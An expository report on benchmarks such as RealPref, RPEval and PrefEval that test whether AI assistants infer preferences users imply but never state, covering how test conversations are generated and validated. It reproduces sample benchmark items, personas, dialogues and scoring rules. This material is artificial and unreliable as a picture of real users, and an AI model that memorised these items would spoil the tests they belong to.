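# Testing whether AI assistants infer preferences that users imply but do not state

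## What it means to imply a preference in conversation

Many AI assistants, programs that hold conversations and carry out requests, now keep notes on their users or reread earlier conversations so that their answers suit the person asking. That is easy enough when the person has stated a preference, such as "I'm a vegetarian". But people also imply what they want without saying it. They might complain about a hotel, turn down three suggestions out of four, or describe a good weekend, leaving the listener to infer what they prefer.

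Researchers use benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers, to test whether an assistant infers preferences that users imply. Most of the users in these benchmarks are fictional. The researchers choose a user's preference, have a language model write conversations in which the user implies it, and then check whether an assistant that has read the conversations follows that preference when answering a later request.

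### One preference, conveyed four ways

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, invented a makeup artist who avoids routine gym workouts because they bore her and prefers spontaneous activities, such as dancing at community events. She conveys this preference in four ways, from the most direct to the least.

In the *direct statement*, the user says in one message that she wants more exercise, avoids the gym, finds it monotonous, and much prefers dancing at local events. The assistant only has to remember what she said.

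In the *contextualized mention*, she first asks for cheap ideas for an active weekend, and the assistant's list includes local events. She replies that she has noticed some dance nights nearby and adds that she has never been into gym routines. Her statement is as plain as before, but it now comes amid other conversation.

In the *stylistic expression*, the user asks how to recharge after a day of clients. When dance classes come up, she says, "I've never understood how people drag themselves onto a treadmill every single day". She adds that improvised salsa nights end up as the highlight of her week. Guo and colleagues forbid the user from using words such as "like", "prefer" and "dislike" here, so she has to convey her preference through rhetorical questions, metaphors, contrasts and displays of feeling.

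The *experience feedback* example spans several conversations. In the first, the user is considering a fitness routine, says she has never stuck with gym workouts for long, and mentions zoning out on the treadmill. In a later one, she says she joined a flash mob dance group on a whim and found it "so much more fun than any gym session I've had". By definition, a reader should need all the conversations in an example of this type to infer the preference.

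The direct statement and the contextualized mention each contain a sentence the assistant could copy into its notes. In the other two cases, the assistant has only a joke about treadmills, or an account of past boredom and one happy evening, and has to infer that the user avoids something.

### Cue, session, strength and scope

A user states an *explicit preference* outright. An *implicit preference* is one the user never states but a listener can infer from what the user recounts, chooses or reacts to. A *cue* is any passage that gives evidence of an implicit preference, such as the treadmill remark or the flash mob story. A *session* is one complete conversation. A user's history may hold many sessions, and most of them may be unrelated to the preference.

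Preferences also differ in *strength*, which is how much the user cares, from a mild liking to a strict requirement, and in *scope*, the range of subjects, people, occasions and times to which they apply. The makeup artist's direct statement leaves little doubt about either, but the treadmill remark is much less clear. Two careful readers could agree that she would rather dance, yet disagree about whether she refuses to set foot in a gym or merely finds gyms dull, and whether a dance class at a gym would suit her.

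The disagreement affects the advice she gets. If an assistant overestimates how strong her preference is, it will never mention a gym, even if she would happily use one in January. It may also suggest salsa when she asks about exercises for her father's bad knee if it overestimates how broadly the preference applies.

### The parts of a test item

A test item has four parts, and the makeup artist's case shows all of them. The *target preference* is the written preference that the researchers hide and treat as the correct answer. The *conversation* contains the cues. The *test query* is a later request, in this case for "ways to stay active in my free time". The fourth part is the scoring.

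Guo and colleagues want a query that doesn't reveal the user's preference and that an assistant unaware of it would naturally answer wrongly, in this case by recommending a gym. In their example, a traveller prefers traditional lodgings to modern hotels. The traveller can ask for accommodation in Japan, but adding that they want to be immersed in the local culture would reveal the preference.

They score the answers in three formats. In the multiple-choice format, the assistant picks among community dance events, group classes at a gym, a structured home programme and a weightlifting schedule. In the true-or-false format, it marks whether a single option would suit her. In the open-ended format, it writes its own answer, and an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores other models' answers against written criteria, gives marks from 1 to 5 for whether the answer shows awareness of the preference,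 conforms to it and is useful.

The judge receives the target preference, the query and the answer, but not the conversation. If the target is a firm refusal to use gyms but the conversation conveys only mild distaste, an assistant that reads the conversation correctly and lists a gym among several ideas will lose marks. The test therefore depends on *fidelity*, meaning how accurately the conversation conveys the content, strength and scope of the target preference.

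### Why inferring differs from finding

Many earlier tests of assistants' memory ask about facts in the user's history. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, point out that real users rarely ask about such facts. Instead, they ask open-ended questions about their lives and expect the assistant to use what it knows about them.

Suppose the makeup artist asked, "What did I tell you about gyms?" If she had stated her preference directly, one sentence in the history would answer her, and a program that searches for passages resembling the question would probably find it. If she had only made the treadmill remark, the assistant would have to find it, recognize that a joke about other people is evidence about the speaker, generalize from treadmills to gym routines, and decide whether the evidence is firm enough to shape an answer. Unlike a stated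 fact, an implied preference usually has several reasonable interpretations, even if one is the most plausible. She may dislike running, or exercising alone, or exercising after a long day on her feet.

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) lists preference inference and long-context retrieval, which means keeping track of a preference through a long conversation, as separate things an assistant needs. The list also includes the ability to write an answer that conforms to a known preference, and the initiative to do all this unprompted.

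Zhao and colleagues also examined attention, the weight a language model gives to each earlier word as it generates text. In Mistral 7B, a small open model, they saw no obvious difference between the attention given to explicit preferences and to implicit ones. They conjecture that the model's trouble with implicit preferences may come from inference as well as retrieval. The evidence is thin, since they compared only four pairs of examples in one model and the passages differed in length.

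### RealPref and RPEval

The makeup artist comes from RealPref, a benchmark that Guo and colleagues released in March 2026 and later revised. It tests whether assistants can pick up preferences over a long history, remember them, and apply them to new situations. The benchmark has 100 invented users and 1,300 pairs of preference and query. Each user has ten original preferences, each of which appears in all four expression types, and three "generalized" preferences, which no conversation conveys directly. For example, one user seeks out street food, quirky guesthouses and unconventional makeup, and the assistant should infer that she would rather see an independent film than a blockbuster.

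Guo and colleagues also sort the preferences by kind:

- A *relative* preference favours one thing over another.
- A *negative* preference is an aversion to one thing, with anything else acceptable.
- An *exclusive* preference accepts one thing and rejects everything else.
- A *positive* preference is a liking without any aversion to the alternatives.

They class the makeup artist's preference as negative, though her fondness for dancing gives it a relative side too.

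Feng and colleagues built RPEval, dated January 2026, around a different worry, that an assistant with a good memory may use it too much. In their opening example, a user who enjoys music with a strong rhythm asks for something to fall asleep to and gets fast tracks. This fault is called *over-personalization*, which means applying a preference where the user would not want it applied. RPEval has 8,255 samples, each of which pairs a preference with an everyday query and has one of three labels. Human annotators checked a test set of 953.

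| Label | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | The preference would not improve the answer and might mislead | The user likes blue and asks for a reading list |
| Support | The preference can improve the answer, but general advice is acceptable too | The user likes spicy food and asks for a restaurant |
| Dominate | The answer must follow the preference, or it will be wrong or the user will firmly reject it | The user is a vegetarian and orders food |

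The label depends on how well the preference matches the request, so the same preference can get different labels. A taste for Sichuan cooking is labelled Support when the user orders food and Ignore when the user checks the weather. The label also depends on the preference's strength, since vegetarianism rules out dishes on a menu in a way that a liking for chillies does not.

RPEval also has an implicit version, in which a dialogue replaces the written preference. Feng and colleagues instruct the model that writes the dialogue to strictly match the strength and scope of the original preference. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) uses a form of this version with a simpler verdict, in which the assistant decides whether to "Apply" or "Suppress" the preferences revealed in each past conversation.

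### The dispute over "implicit"

Researchers agree that an implicit preference is one the user does not state. They disagree about what counts as stating it.

PrefEval, the benchmark of Zhao and colleagues, pairs each of 1,000 preferences with a query and conveys each preference in three forms. In the *explicit* form, the user states it in one sentence. In the *choice-based* form, the user asks for a suggestion, the assistant offers four options of which only one fits the preference, and the user accepts or rejects options. In the *persona-driven* form, the user talks about something else for four to eight turns and reveals the preference in a single sentence. Zhao and colleagues count the last two forms as implicit.

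Guo and colleagues object that the user in effect states the preference in both forms. In their view, the choice-based user names the option they want and says why, and the persona-driven user announces the preference mid-discussion. The persona-driven form resembles their own category of contextualized mention, which they class as explicit.

They seem to be right about the persona-driven form. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a school librarian planning a reading event mentions usually preferring places with a café where they can get a gluten-free snack "due to my severe intolerance". An assistant has to find that sentence among the talk of children's books, but has little left to infer once it does.

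The choice-based form is more mixed. Guo and colleagues cite a user who plainly states a preference, saying that documentaries hold no interest and asking for a comedy or a thriller. But PrefEval also has a user who picks the video game *Horizon Zero Dawn* from a list of four and says only that the others "don't quite appeal to me". The target preference is a dislike of pixel art, which the user never mentions. A reader has to infer it by noticing that the assistant described all three rejected games as having pixel art, so the objection does not apply to this example.

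RealPref's implicit conversations also contain near-statements. In the stylistic expression, the makeup artist says she would "rather end up in a train of laughter" over someone else's footwork than count repetitions in a gym mirror. Guo and colleagues banned the word "prefer", but their instructions to the model that writes these conversations recommend "would rather". They suggest that a user could convey a preference for science fiction over art films by saying that they tried *The Tree of Life* but would "much rather rewatch Dune".

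The sentence in the last example states a preference between two films but only hints at a preference between two kinds of film. Whether it counts as explicit therefore depends on how broad the target preference is, so a list of forbidden verbs can't separate stated preferences from implied ones. It makes more sense to ask whether any passage states the target preference at its full strength and scope and, if none does, how much the reader has to infer.

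Other researchers use "implicit" differently. In *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), a benchmark of travel requests, an implicit preference is one that the user knows about but the assistant cannot observe until the user reveals it in dialogue. The benchmark gives these preferences to a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the user from a written profile. The assistant has to work out that it should ask, and a plain answer makes the preference explicit. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) also examines what an assistant can uncover through conversation, using tasks that range from a game of Twenty Questions to personalized summaries. It contrasts this with most earlier benchmarks, which measure how well models apply known preferences.

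*Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively* (2025) starts from a user's stated preference and looks for the motive behind it. Its scoring guide gives at most 0.39 out of 1 to an inference that merely rephrases the stated preference, and 0.9 or more to one that uncovers a hidden motive. The makeup artist's motive might be relief from routine, since she says, "I get my fill of routine at work".

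*CUE-Mem* (2026), a benchmark of conversations with images and sound, uses the strictest definition. The evidence for an implicit preference must be in a picture or a recording and not in the dialogue, so the treadmill remark would not qualify. Visual evidence is at the edge or in the background of the image. An assistant could be good at interpreting remarks but bad at asking questions or noticing objects in photographs, so results under one of these definitions do not carry over to another.

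### Hard cases

Users can imply a preference by rejecting an option and giving a reason. In one PrefEval conversation, a user choosing a snack for an office potluck picks the fruit salad and explains that they would "rather avoid anything with peanuts or peanut butter". The target preference is "I'm allergic to peanuts". The user says what they want to avoid but not how important it is to avoid it. Someone who merely dislikes peanut butter could say the same thing as someone with a dangerous allergy, and an assistant should treat them differently. When the user gives no reason, it is also unclear what they want to avoid. Another user chooses a salad bar for lunch and says that the other places "don't work for me". The target preference is a severe gluten intolerance, but the user might just want a light meal. Zhao and colleagues design the options so that the choice makes the preference highly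 probable, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee the right inference.

PrefEval classes "I have a phobia of birds" as an explicit preference, although the sentence describes a medical condition and expresses no wish. The librarian's "severe intolerance" is also a condition, but Zhao and colleagues call that preference implicit. They classify the two differently because of where the sentence comes in the conversation, not because of what it says. It seems more consistent to call both explicit about avoiding the thing itself, because everyone knows what follows from a phobia or an intolerance, and "severe" also conveys the strength.

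The librarian's target preference is also broader than the conversation clearly implies. The target is to avoid *restaurants that serve* food containing gluten, but someone content with a café that has a gluten-free snack does not obviously avoid such places. An assistant that recommended an Italian restaurant with a good gluten-free menu would be consistent with the conversation but violate the target preference.

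In RealPref, every original preference comes with an event after which the user begins to like or dislike something. One user gives up sugary sodas after they leave her sluggish at a beauty workshop. Guo and colleagues wrote her profile so that this preference lasts, but a listener who heard only about the workshop could not tell a lasting change from one bad afternoon. Similarly, one delightful evening at the flash mob gives a user good reason to go dancing again, but it is fairly weak evidence that she dislikes gyms. Her earlier admission that she never sticks with gym workouts is better evidence, because it covers many attempts.

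A repeated habit is less likely to be an accident than a single choice, but repetition does little to establish how broad a preference is. Guo and colleagues suggest that the science fiction fan might mention having watched *Blade Runner 2049* five times. That shows a liking for the film, and perhaps for films like it, but is no evidence about art films, which the target preference ranks lower. Habits can also have causes other than taste. Feng and colleagues give the example of a user who habitually eats fast food on weekdays and asks about holiday dining, and they label the pair Ignore. The habit may come from a short lunch break, and even a real fondness for burgers would be weak evidence of where the user wants to eat on holiday.

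## How the conversations are generated

A test can use a *fixed transcript*, in which a language model writes both sides of the conversation in advance and every assistant under test reads the same text. It can instead use a *live dialogue*, in which a simulated user with the target preference talks with each assistant, so the conversations differ.

RPEval and RealPref both use fixed transcripts, produced in different ways. For RPEval, Feng and colleagues turn a written preference into a dialogue. For RealPref, Guo and colleagues invent a person, that person's life and an event that explains the preference, and then write conversations about the event.

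### Rewriting a stated preference

Guo and colleagues start with the preferences and write each query to suit one, while Feng and colleagues write the queries first.

The conversations start from 100 everyday scenarios, each consisting of an activity and a reason for it, such as choosing a restaurant for a group of friends so that they can relax together. Twenty scenarios were written by hand. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, generated the rest over several rounds, each time given a random sample of the existing scenarios as examples. It then filled in who, when and where, and wrote five to ten short queries for each scenario, about 800 in all, such as "Our family is going on a trip, do you have any recommendations?"

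Next, the model received a query and one of the three labels (Ignore, Support or Dominate) and wrote five to ten preferences to fit the label. For a query about a family trip and the label Ignore, it might write that the user enjoys horror films. This produced about 15,000 combinations of preference, query and label. Because the model wrote each query before the preferences, the query can't contain hints about them. This order also gives the benchmark many preferences that an assistant should ignore.

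At this point each preference was a simple sentence such as "User likes [something]." Feng and colleagues then gave GPT-4.1 further written instructions to revise the sentence so that it did not mention the situation in the query and its tone reflected how much the user cares. GPT-4.1 also graded every combination on three criteria, and the researchers kept only those with full marks. The resulting benchmark is uneven, with 5,012 samples labeled Ignore, 2,366 Support and 877 Dominate.

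All of this yields preferences in plain writing. The step that hides them is called Explicit2Implicit. Its only input is the written preference, without the query or the label, and its output is a complete dialogue between a user and an assistant. The instructions to the model amount to this:

- Write a dialogue of about five turns, longer or shorter as needed, in everyday language.
- Have the user reveal the preference by replying to the assistant or recounting experiences, and not by stating or defining it.
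- Avoid announcements such as "this is my preference", and avoid lists of options for the user to pick from.
- Match the strength and scope of the written preference strictly. The prompt includes this demand twice, with the reason that the written preferences are very clear about both.

The last demand is hard to reconcile with the second. For example, one of Feng and colleagues' written preferences is that the user does not like films longer than two hours. The user could describe fidgeting through a three-hour epic, but the limit might then be anywhere below three hours. Adding that a film of an hour and fifty minutes felt short would narrow the range, but still wouldn't identify two hours as the limit. The user could convey the limit most quickly by saying "I can't sit through anything over two hours", but that states the preference. To meet both demands in five turns, a model must either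 invent several well-chosen experiences or give up some precision.

The lost precision matters because the labels do not change. The test set has one version with written preferences and one with dialogues, and both have the same number of each label. Feng and colleagues label the film preference Dominate when the user asks for recent films, because an assistant that suggests long ones has failed. If the dialogue conveys only that one epic felt too long, Support would be the better label, but the benchmark still counts Dominate as correct.

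The Explicit2Implicit prompt also contains no rule about what the scripted assistant may know. One model writes both speakers and is given the preference, so the scripted assistant could guess the preference implausibly early or state it for the user. In *HorizonBench* (2026), by contrast, a model outlines the dialogue before writing it, and the scripted assistant may refer only to preferences that it knew beforehand or that the user has already expressed in the conversation.

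*From Profiling to Synthesis* (2026) uses a prompt that has a model write the whole dialogue at once, following a fixed structure. The user first describes a task without revealing any preference, and the scripted assistant, which "cannot see hidden preferences", produces a draft. The user then asks for revisions, and each request introduces one to three preferences. This is a sensible way to get cues into a conversation, since people often discover what they want when they see a draft that isn't right. But the prompt forbids the user to state preferences explicitly and also requires every preference to appear "explicitly and concretely somewhere in the dialogue", so a model could easily satisfy the second instruction by breaking the first.

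### Growing a preference from a life event

Guo and colleagues first drew 150 one-sentence descriptions from PersonaHub, a public collection of a billion invented personas, and discarded the odd ones, such as those that described a couple. GPT-4.1 expanded the remaining 137 into profiles with a name, year of birth, education, occupation, economic and marital status, and about five sentences on personality and habits. A second round of manual filtering left 100 profiles.

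For each profile, the model wrote about a dozen dated life events. The makeup artist, for example, graduates in 2011, collaborates with local salons from 2014 and launches a channel of product reviews in 2016. The model then wrote twelve preferences, and Guo and colleagues kept ten. The topics came from a pool of 37, ranging from snacks to commuting. Some were drawn at random, and the model chose the others. Guo and colleagues told the model to avoid preferences that an assistant could guess without reading anything, such as a dislike of fast food. They also asked for some preferences that are neither healthy nor sensible, because an assistant that always gives healthy, sensible advice would otherwise do well by luck.

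The model then invented a dated event to explain each preference, such as a beauty workshop that put one user off sugary sodas. In the finished conversations, the event appears to cause the preference. Because the model wrote the preference first, the event is always consistent with it.

The model wrote the experience-feedback conversations from the profile, the life events, the preference, and the originating event with its date. It had to produce two or three sessions of one to three exchanges each. The user opens each session with some other topic or request and reveals the preference through fragments of experience, behaviour and passing remarks. An early session may take place before the event, when the user is still willing to try the thing they will later avoid. In later sessions the user reports what happened.

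Two further instructions are meant to keep the preference hidden. No single session may be enough to infer it, and the scripted assistant must not infer it too early. The published example does not follow either instruction closely. The makeup artist's second session, about the flash mob, conveys most of the target preference by itself, because she also says she will look for other dance events. The first session mainly adds that she has long had trouble with gyms.

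The scripted assistant's replies also reveal parts of the target preference, which describes gym workouts as "monotonous" and praises "spontaneous" activities such as dancing. In the first session, the user says only that she gets bored easily, and the assistant replies with advice for people who find traditional routines "monotonous". That could be a coincidence, but in the stylistic-expression conversation the assistant contrasts dancing with gym routines that become "a bit mechanical" and mentions her "spontaneous dance nights" before she has used the word "spontaneous". An assistant under test reads these replies along with the user's messages, so it can pick up the preference from them, even though the scripted assistant was not supposed to have access to it.

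Guo and colleagues then assemble a history for each user. They arrange the preference sessions by date among ordinary conversations about the user's life, such as one in which the makeup artist asks for foundation that will last through a wedding. These sessions total only two or three thousand tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. To lengthen the history, they add sessions that reveal nothing about the user, such as a request for help with a Wi-Fi connection.

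The position of the inserted sessions matters as well as their length. Sessions scattered through the history separate the cues from one another, while sessions at the end separate all the cues from the test query. Two of the six configurations have the same total length, 142,000 tokens, so researchers can compare the two effects without changing the length. One scatters 140,000 tokens of unrelated conversation through the history, and the other scatters 35,000 and puts 105,000 at the end. The longest configuration has 247,000 tokens.

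Adding unrelated sessions makes the cues harder to find but not harder to interpret, because nothing in those sessions looks like a preference. In *PersonaMem-v2*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) put the cues themselves inside unrelated tasks, arguing that people mostly use chatbots as tools and reveal things about themselves in passing. For example, a user might ask for help polishing an email that happens to mention what they eat. Each preference becomes a conversation of two to six turns, and a user's conversations total 32,000 tokens, or 128,000 with added sessions on programming and mathematics.

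In this design, unlike in the makeup artist's conversations, the email may be someone else's, or the user may have made it up to try out the chatbot. Jiang and colleagues include such cases on purpose, so the assistant has to work out whose preference it is reading about before inferring what that preference is.

### An illustration: one preference, two methods

In an example invented for this report, the target preference is: "In his free time, the user usually chooses quiet places over lively ones, but he will happily put up with noise for a special occasion." The word "usually" and the exception make the preference moderate in strength, and its scope is free time.

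In the rewriting method, the model drafts a user preference and then revises it. In one example, the scenario is choosing a restaurant for a group of friends, and the query is "I'm seeing some old friends on Saturday, any idea where we could eat?" The intended label is Support, since a quiet restaurant would suit the user but a list of good restaurants would also be acceptable. The model first writes the preference as "User likes quiet places". Its revision adds how strong the preference is, when it applies and what the exception is, without mentioning restaurants or friends.

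Explicit2Implicit receives only the revised sentence. In the resulting dialogue, the user asks how to spend a free afternoon, and the assistant suggests a street market. The user replies that he went last Sunday, left after ten minutes and ended up in the nearby library garden, "as per usual". The assistant asks whether an evening concert would be too much. He says he stayed at a karaoke bar until two for his sister's fortieth birthday and would do it again for her.

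Each part of the target has a cue. The market and the garden convey the content, "as per usual" conveys a habit, and the karaoke bar conveys the exception. If the model had left out the karaoke bar, the dialogue would still read well and imply a liking for quiet, but an assistant could not know about the exception. The dialogue is a little too neat, because every line relates to the preference.

*From a life event.* The persona is a school bus driver who restores old radios. His profile lists a sister, and his life events include a move to the city in 2021. The target preference is the same. The originating event is an evening in 2022 when friends cancelled a trip to a packed food hall and he spent the time in a nearly empty tearoom instead.

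In the first session, soon after the move, he asks for the liveliest places in his new neighbourhood. In the second, he asks how to get rid of a headache and mentions that he has had one after visiting the food hall three Fridays in a row. In the third, some months later, he wants a small present for the owner of the tearoom, where he now spends his Fridays with a crossword. He adds that he will miss this week because he is going to his sister's birthday at a karaoke bar.

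The first session on its own suggests the opposite of the target preference. The second could be about his health, and the third about tea or the owner's company. An assistant has to combine them and notice that his habits changed. The history sounds more realistic than the dialogue about the free afternoon, but it conveys the scope of the preference less well, because all the evidence concerns Friday evenings and the target covers free time in general. The only evidence for the exception is one birthday, which he might be dreading.

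### A simulated user who answers questions

In a live dialogue, the researchers write the target preference and instructions for playing the user, but not the conversation.

In the latent-information benchmark, *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, language models play three roles: a User, the Assistant under test and a Judge. In its question-answering task, the User makes a request, such as for restaurants to try in Mumbai, and has one to three preferences hidden from the Assistant. At each turn, the Assistant asks one question and the User answers briefly and truthfully. Outside the conversation, the Assistant then writes a full answer to the request, and the Judge checks it against all the preferences. The dialogue ends when an answer satisfies them all or after ten turns.

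In one example the hidden preference is "I avoid spicy foods". GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, asks about cuisines, then formal or casual dining, then dietary restrictions, and the User replies, "I avoid eating spicy foods entirely." Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, spends three questions on the regions, dishes and festivals of India and gets the same reply only at its fifth question. The User states the hidden preference outright in both conversations, so neither assistant has to infer it. The assistants differ in how soon they ask the right question.

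The User in this example also changes the preference. In all four published conversations it adds "entirely", which makes the preference stronger than the target. In a conversation with another small model, Mistral 7B, it says it would like to try biryani, which is often spicy, two turns before revealing that it avoids spicy food. The target does not mention biryani, and the simulated user made up this detail when it had to answer a question about dishes.

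*PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar design to preferences about explanations. It assigns problems from ten existing benchmarks of mathematics, science and social reasoning to 100 invented people. For each pair of person and problem, a model chooses the attributes that matter, such as technical vocabulary or the use of analogies. The model then gives each attribute a value (what the person wants) and a weight (how much it matters compared with the others).

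The simulated user is *passive*, meaning it answers the question it gets and volunteers nothing. Li, Bose and colleagues chose this so that a talkative user could not make up for an assistant that asks poor questions. They test each assistant without any information about the user, after a dialogue of up to five turns, and with the full list of the user's preferences. The score compares the answer after the dialogue with the other two. It is 0 if that answer is only as good as the one given without any information, 100 if it is as good as the one given with the full list, and negative if the dialogue made the answer worse.

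Scores were negative for 29.0% of the combinations of model and benchmark. The assistants asked only about 1.5 questions on average. In a published example, the user is a 70-year-old flower arranger in Hanoi with 23 preferences, including diagrams, gardening analogies and patient reassurance. She needs help with a problem about the proportion of girls at a school party. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, asks whether she wants the solution step by step, and she answers, "Step by step." It then asks her to confirm the numbers in the problem, and she confirms them. Its final answer is correct and in steps but contains no diagrams or analogies. It scores 2.56 out of 5, compared with 2.82 for the generic answer.

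The conversation contained no evidence of her other preferences, so it would be misleading to say that the assistant failed to infer them. A fixed transcript is supposed to contain that evidence. With a passive user, the assistant has to obtain it by asking questions, so a low score may reflect poor questions, poor inference or poor use of what it learned.

A passive user can also supply false evidence. The simulated user in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) gives a short, direct answer when a question matches a preference on its list. When a question is unrelated to the list, the user says it has no strong preference or leaves the choice to the assistant. This keeps the test simple, but it treats anything the researchers left off the list as something the user doesn't care about.

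The latent-information benchmark also includes a version with an active user, who sees a draft after each question and may comment on it instead of answering. The task is to summarize a text to the user's taste. GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 64% of patent documents with a passive user and on all of them with an active one. The researchers expected this because an active user reveals preferences directly. They consider the passive user more realistic because people rarely stay so engaged or know their own preferences so well.

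### A simulated user who only reacts

A live user can also leave the preference unstated and reveal it through reactions to what the assistant does. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PB-GRPO*, built such users to train a model, not to compare finished assistants. Their training library has 128 people and 32 hidden preferences, each shared by four people with different manners and circumstances. A separate set of 100 people is used for evaluation.

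One simulated user is a design student whose father keeps comparing her with a successful cousin. Her hidden preference is for someone to listen without judging or giving advice. She begins by saying that she has felt worn out lately. Her instructions are to open up if the assistant listens and acknowledges the pressure, and to give shorter answers and withdraw if it gives advice or mentions other successful designers. The assistant has up to eight rounds to notice the change and adjust.

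The cue here is a response to the assistant's own behaviour, so the clearest evidence appears more often when the assistant makes more mistakes, and may never appear if it makes none. Another model scores the whole conversation, including early errors and any recovery from them.

Wang and colleagues hide the preference and the rules for her reactions from the assistant, but apparently show it her description and the scenario. The scenario ends by explaining that she hopes for a chance to say how exhausted she is, not for more suggestions about how to improve. If the assistant sees that sentence, it can read the preference before she says anything.

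*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemPABench, a benchmark about how people want an assistant to behave, such as how much it should explain or whether it may send a message without asking first. Each of its four simulated users has 14 such preferences at work and 14 in private life, some of which are the same. Each user goes through 99 sessions with the assistant over four fictional months and keeps notes, such as "it tends to over-explain", so a user who has corrected the same mistake twice may reply more sharply the third time.

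These preferences suit live dialogue particularly well, because the user in MemPABench reacts to the behavior of the assistant under test. In a fixed transcript, a user who complains about a long explanation is responding to a scripted assistant, and the assistant under test might never have written so much.

Live dialogues can wander, however, and the assistant may never face a choice that would show whether it inferred the user's preference. Li, Chen and colleagues therefore build such a choice into the task. The user's request leaves out information the assistant needs, so the assistant has to decide, for example, how to ask for it. All the options are feasible, and each looks different to the user.

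The simulated user reacts live and is instructed not to name the preference. Automatic rules and an LLM judge also check each message before the assistant sees it, and the judge blocks any message that gives the preference away. A later audit of all the runs found no leaks. Two human annotators read a sample of sessions and judged that the reactions conveyed the preference in 99.3% of cases.

### Control, cost, naturalness and accidental statement

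The ratings below rest on the published prompts, examples and procedures.

| Method | Control over the evidence | Cost of testing another assistant | Naturalness | Risk of stating the preference by accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a preference (RPEval) | High | Low | Low, since every line serves the preference | Moderate |
| Life event (RealPref) | Fairly high | Low to moderate, because the histories are long | Fairly high | Moderate, and the scripted assistant may be the one to state it |
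| Live user who answers questions | Low | High | Mixed | Very high, since a good question gets a direct answer |
| Live user who reacts | Low to moderate | Very high | Potentially high | High without filters, low with them |

Control over the conversation matters most when testing the strength and scope of a preference. If a fixed transcript lacks the exception for special occasions, a researcher can notice this before the test and have the model rewrite it. With a live dialogue, researchers can set only the target and the user's instructions in advance. The word "entirely" or a taste for biryani may still appear during the test, possibly for one assistant and not another.

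Live conversations are much more expensive to run than tests with a fixed transcript, which each new assistant only has to read before answering. In the latent-information benchmark, every turn takes a question and an answer from the Assistant, a reply from the User and a verdict from the Judge, or up to 40 model calls per request. The User and the Judge also have to be strong models to be reliable, and the expense limited how many assistants and topics the researchers could test. In MemPABench, every assistant must go through all 376 live sessions, the total for its four users, to build up its own history. Li, Chen and colleagues paired four memory systems with four language models, which comes to about 6,000 sessions.

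Naturalness is harder to judge, and whether any of these users resemble real ones is a separate question. Live dialogue at least lets the assistant ask about an ambiguous remark, as a person would, whereas an assistant tested on a fixed transcript can't add to the questions already in it. But a user who says only "Step by step" is not obviously more lifelike than the makeup artist with her treadmill joke.

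A benchmark can also mix the methods, as MemPABench does. Five of its 99 sessions are transcripts that Li, Chen and colleagues wrote in advance and replay to every assistant. In each one, something goes wrong and the user's preference changes as a result. For example, a message goes out too early, and the user wants to approve such messages from then on. The assistants have had different conversations before these sessions, but they all get the same evidence that the preference has changed.

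## Checking that the preference can be inferred, and only from the conversation

The conversation in a test item must contain enough evidence for a careful reader to infer the target preference. No other part of the item, such as the wording of the query, the answer options or the user's age and job, may reveal the answer, because an assistant could then score well without reading the conversation.

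### One cue, several preferences

The makeup artist's treadmill joke fits at least three preferences: finding gym routines dull (the target), disliking running, and disliking exercising alone. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that before she says anything there is a 10% chance she has each preference and a 70% chance she has none of them. Suppose also that the chance she makes the joke is 20% if she has any one of the three and 2% if she has none.

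Bayes' theorem gives each new probability as the starting probability times the probability of the joke in that case, divided by the sum of these products over all four cases. The products are 0.02 for each of the three preferences and 0.014 for none of them, which add up to 0.074. The probability of each preference therefore rises to 0.02 / 0.074, or about 27%. The joke is evidence that something about treadmills bothers her, but it leaves the three explanations equally likely, so even a perfect reader could not choose between them.

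A second cue can separate the candidate preferences. In one of her experience-feedback sessions, she says she zones out doing "the same treadmill or weights routine over and over". Suppose the probability of her saying this is 30% if gym routines bore her, 10% if she dislikes exercising alone, 5% if she dislikes running and 2% otherwise. If the two remarks are independent given her preference, the target preference becomes the most probable.

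| Possible preference | At the start | After the joke | After both remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds gym routines dull (target) | 10% | 27% | 65% |
| Dislikes exercising alone | 10% | 27% | 22% |
| Dislikes running | 10% | 27% | 11% |
| None of these | 70% | 19% | 3% |

How strongly a cue supports the target preference depends on how much more likely the cue is if the user has that preference than if they have a rival one. Checking only that the cue fits the target is an easy mistake. *IP-Dialog* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which the assistant has to infer a user's attributes, such as age, income or personality, and then answer a question to suit that person. GPT-4o wrote one exchange for each attribute, then judged, yes or no, whether a reader could infer the attribute from it.

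In an example from their prompts, the attribute is low agreeableness, and the user grumbles that everywhere is full of people and libraries are boring. A disagreeable person might well say this, but the user also has low extraversion, which explains a complaint about crowds at least as well. A yes-or-no question about agreeableness does not cover that other explanation.

Readers find it much easier to see that a remark fits a given attribute than to work out which attribute it reveals. When reviewers saw the intended attributes, they judged that 92.0% of the utterances reflected them. When two annotators had to infer the attributes of 100 users, choosing from a list of possible values, only 62.0% of their answers were right. Random answers would score 2%, so the dialogues do contain evidence of the attributes. Most of the errors came from picking the wrong kind of attribute, for example reading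 a remark as a sign of income when it was about personality.

### The Easy Test and the Blind Test

Guo and colleagues checked RealPref against both requirements. In their *Easy Test*, the reader answers the test question after seeing only the sessions that convey the preference, rather than the full history. Human testers answered 200 randomly chosen multiple-choice questions, half with stylistic cues and half with experience cues. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, answered all the questions of both kinds. In the *Blind Test*, the same model answered without seeing any conversation.

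| Test | Who answered | Multiple choice (chance 0.25) | True or false (chance 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy Test, stylistic cues | Humans | 0.980 | Not tested |
| Easy Test, experience cues | Humans | 0.960 | Not tested |
| Easy Test, stylistic cues | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.972 | 0.969 |
| Easy Test, experience cues | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.959 | 0.952 |
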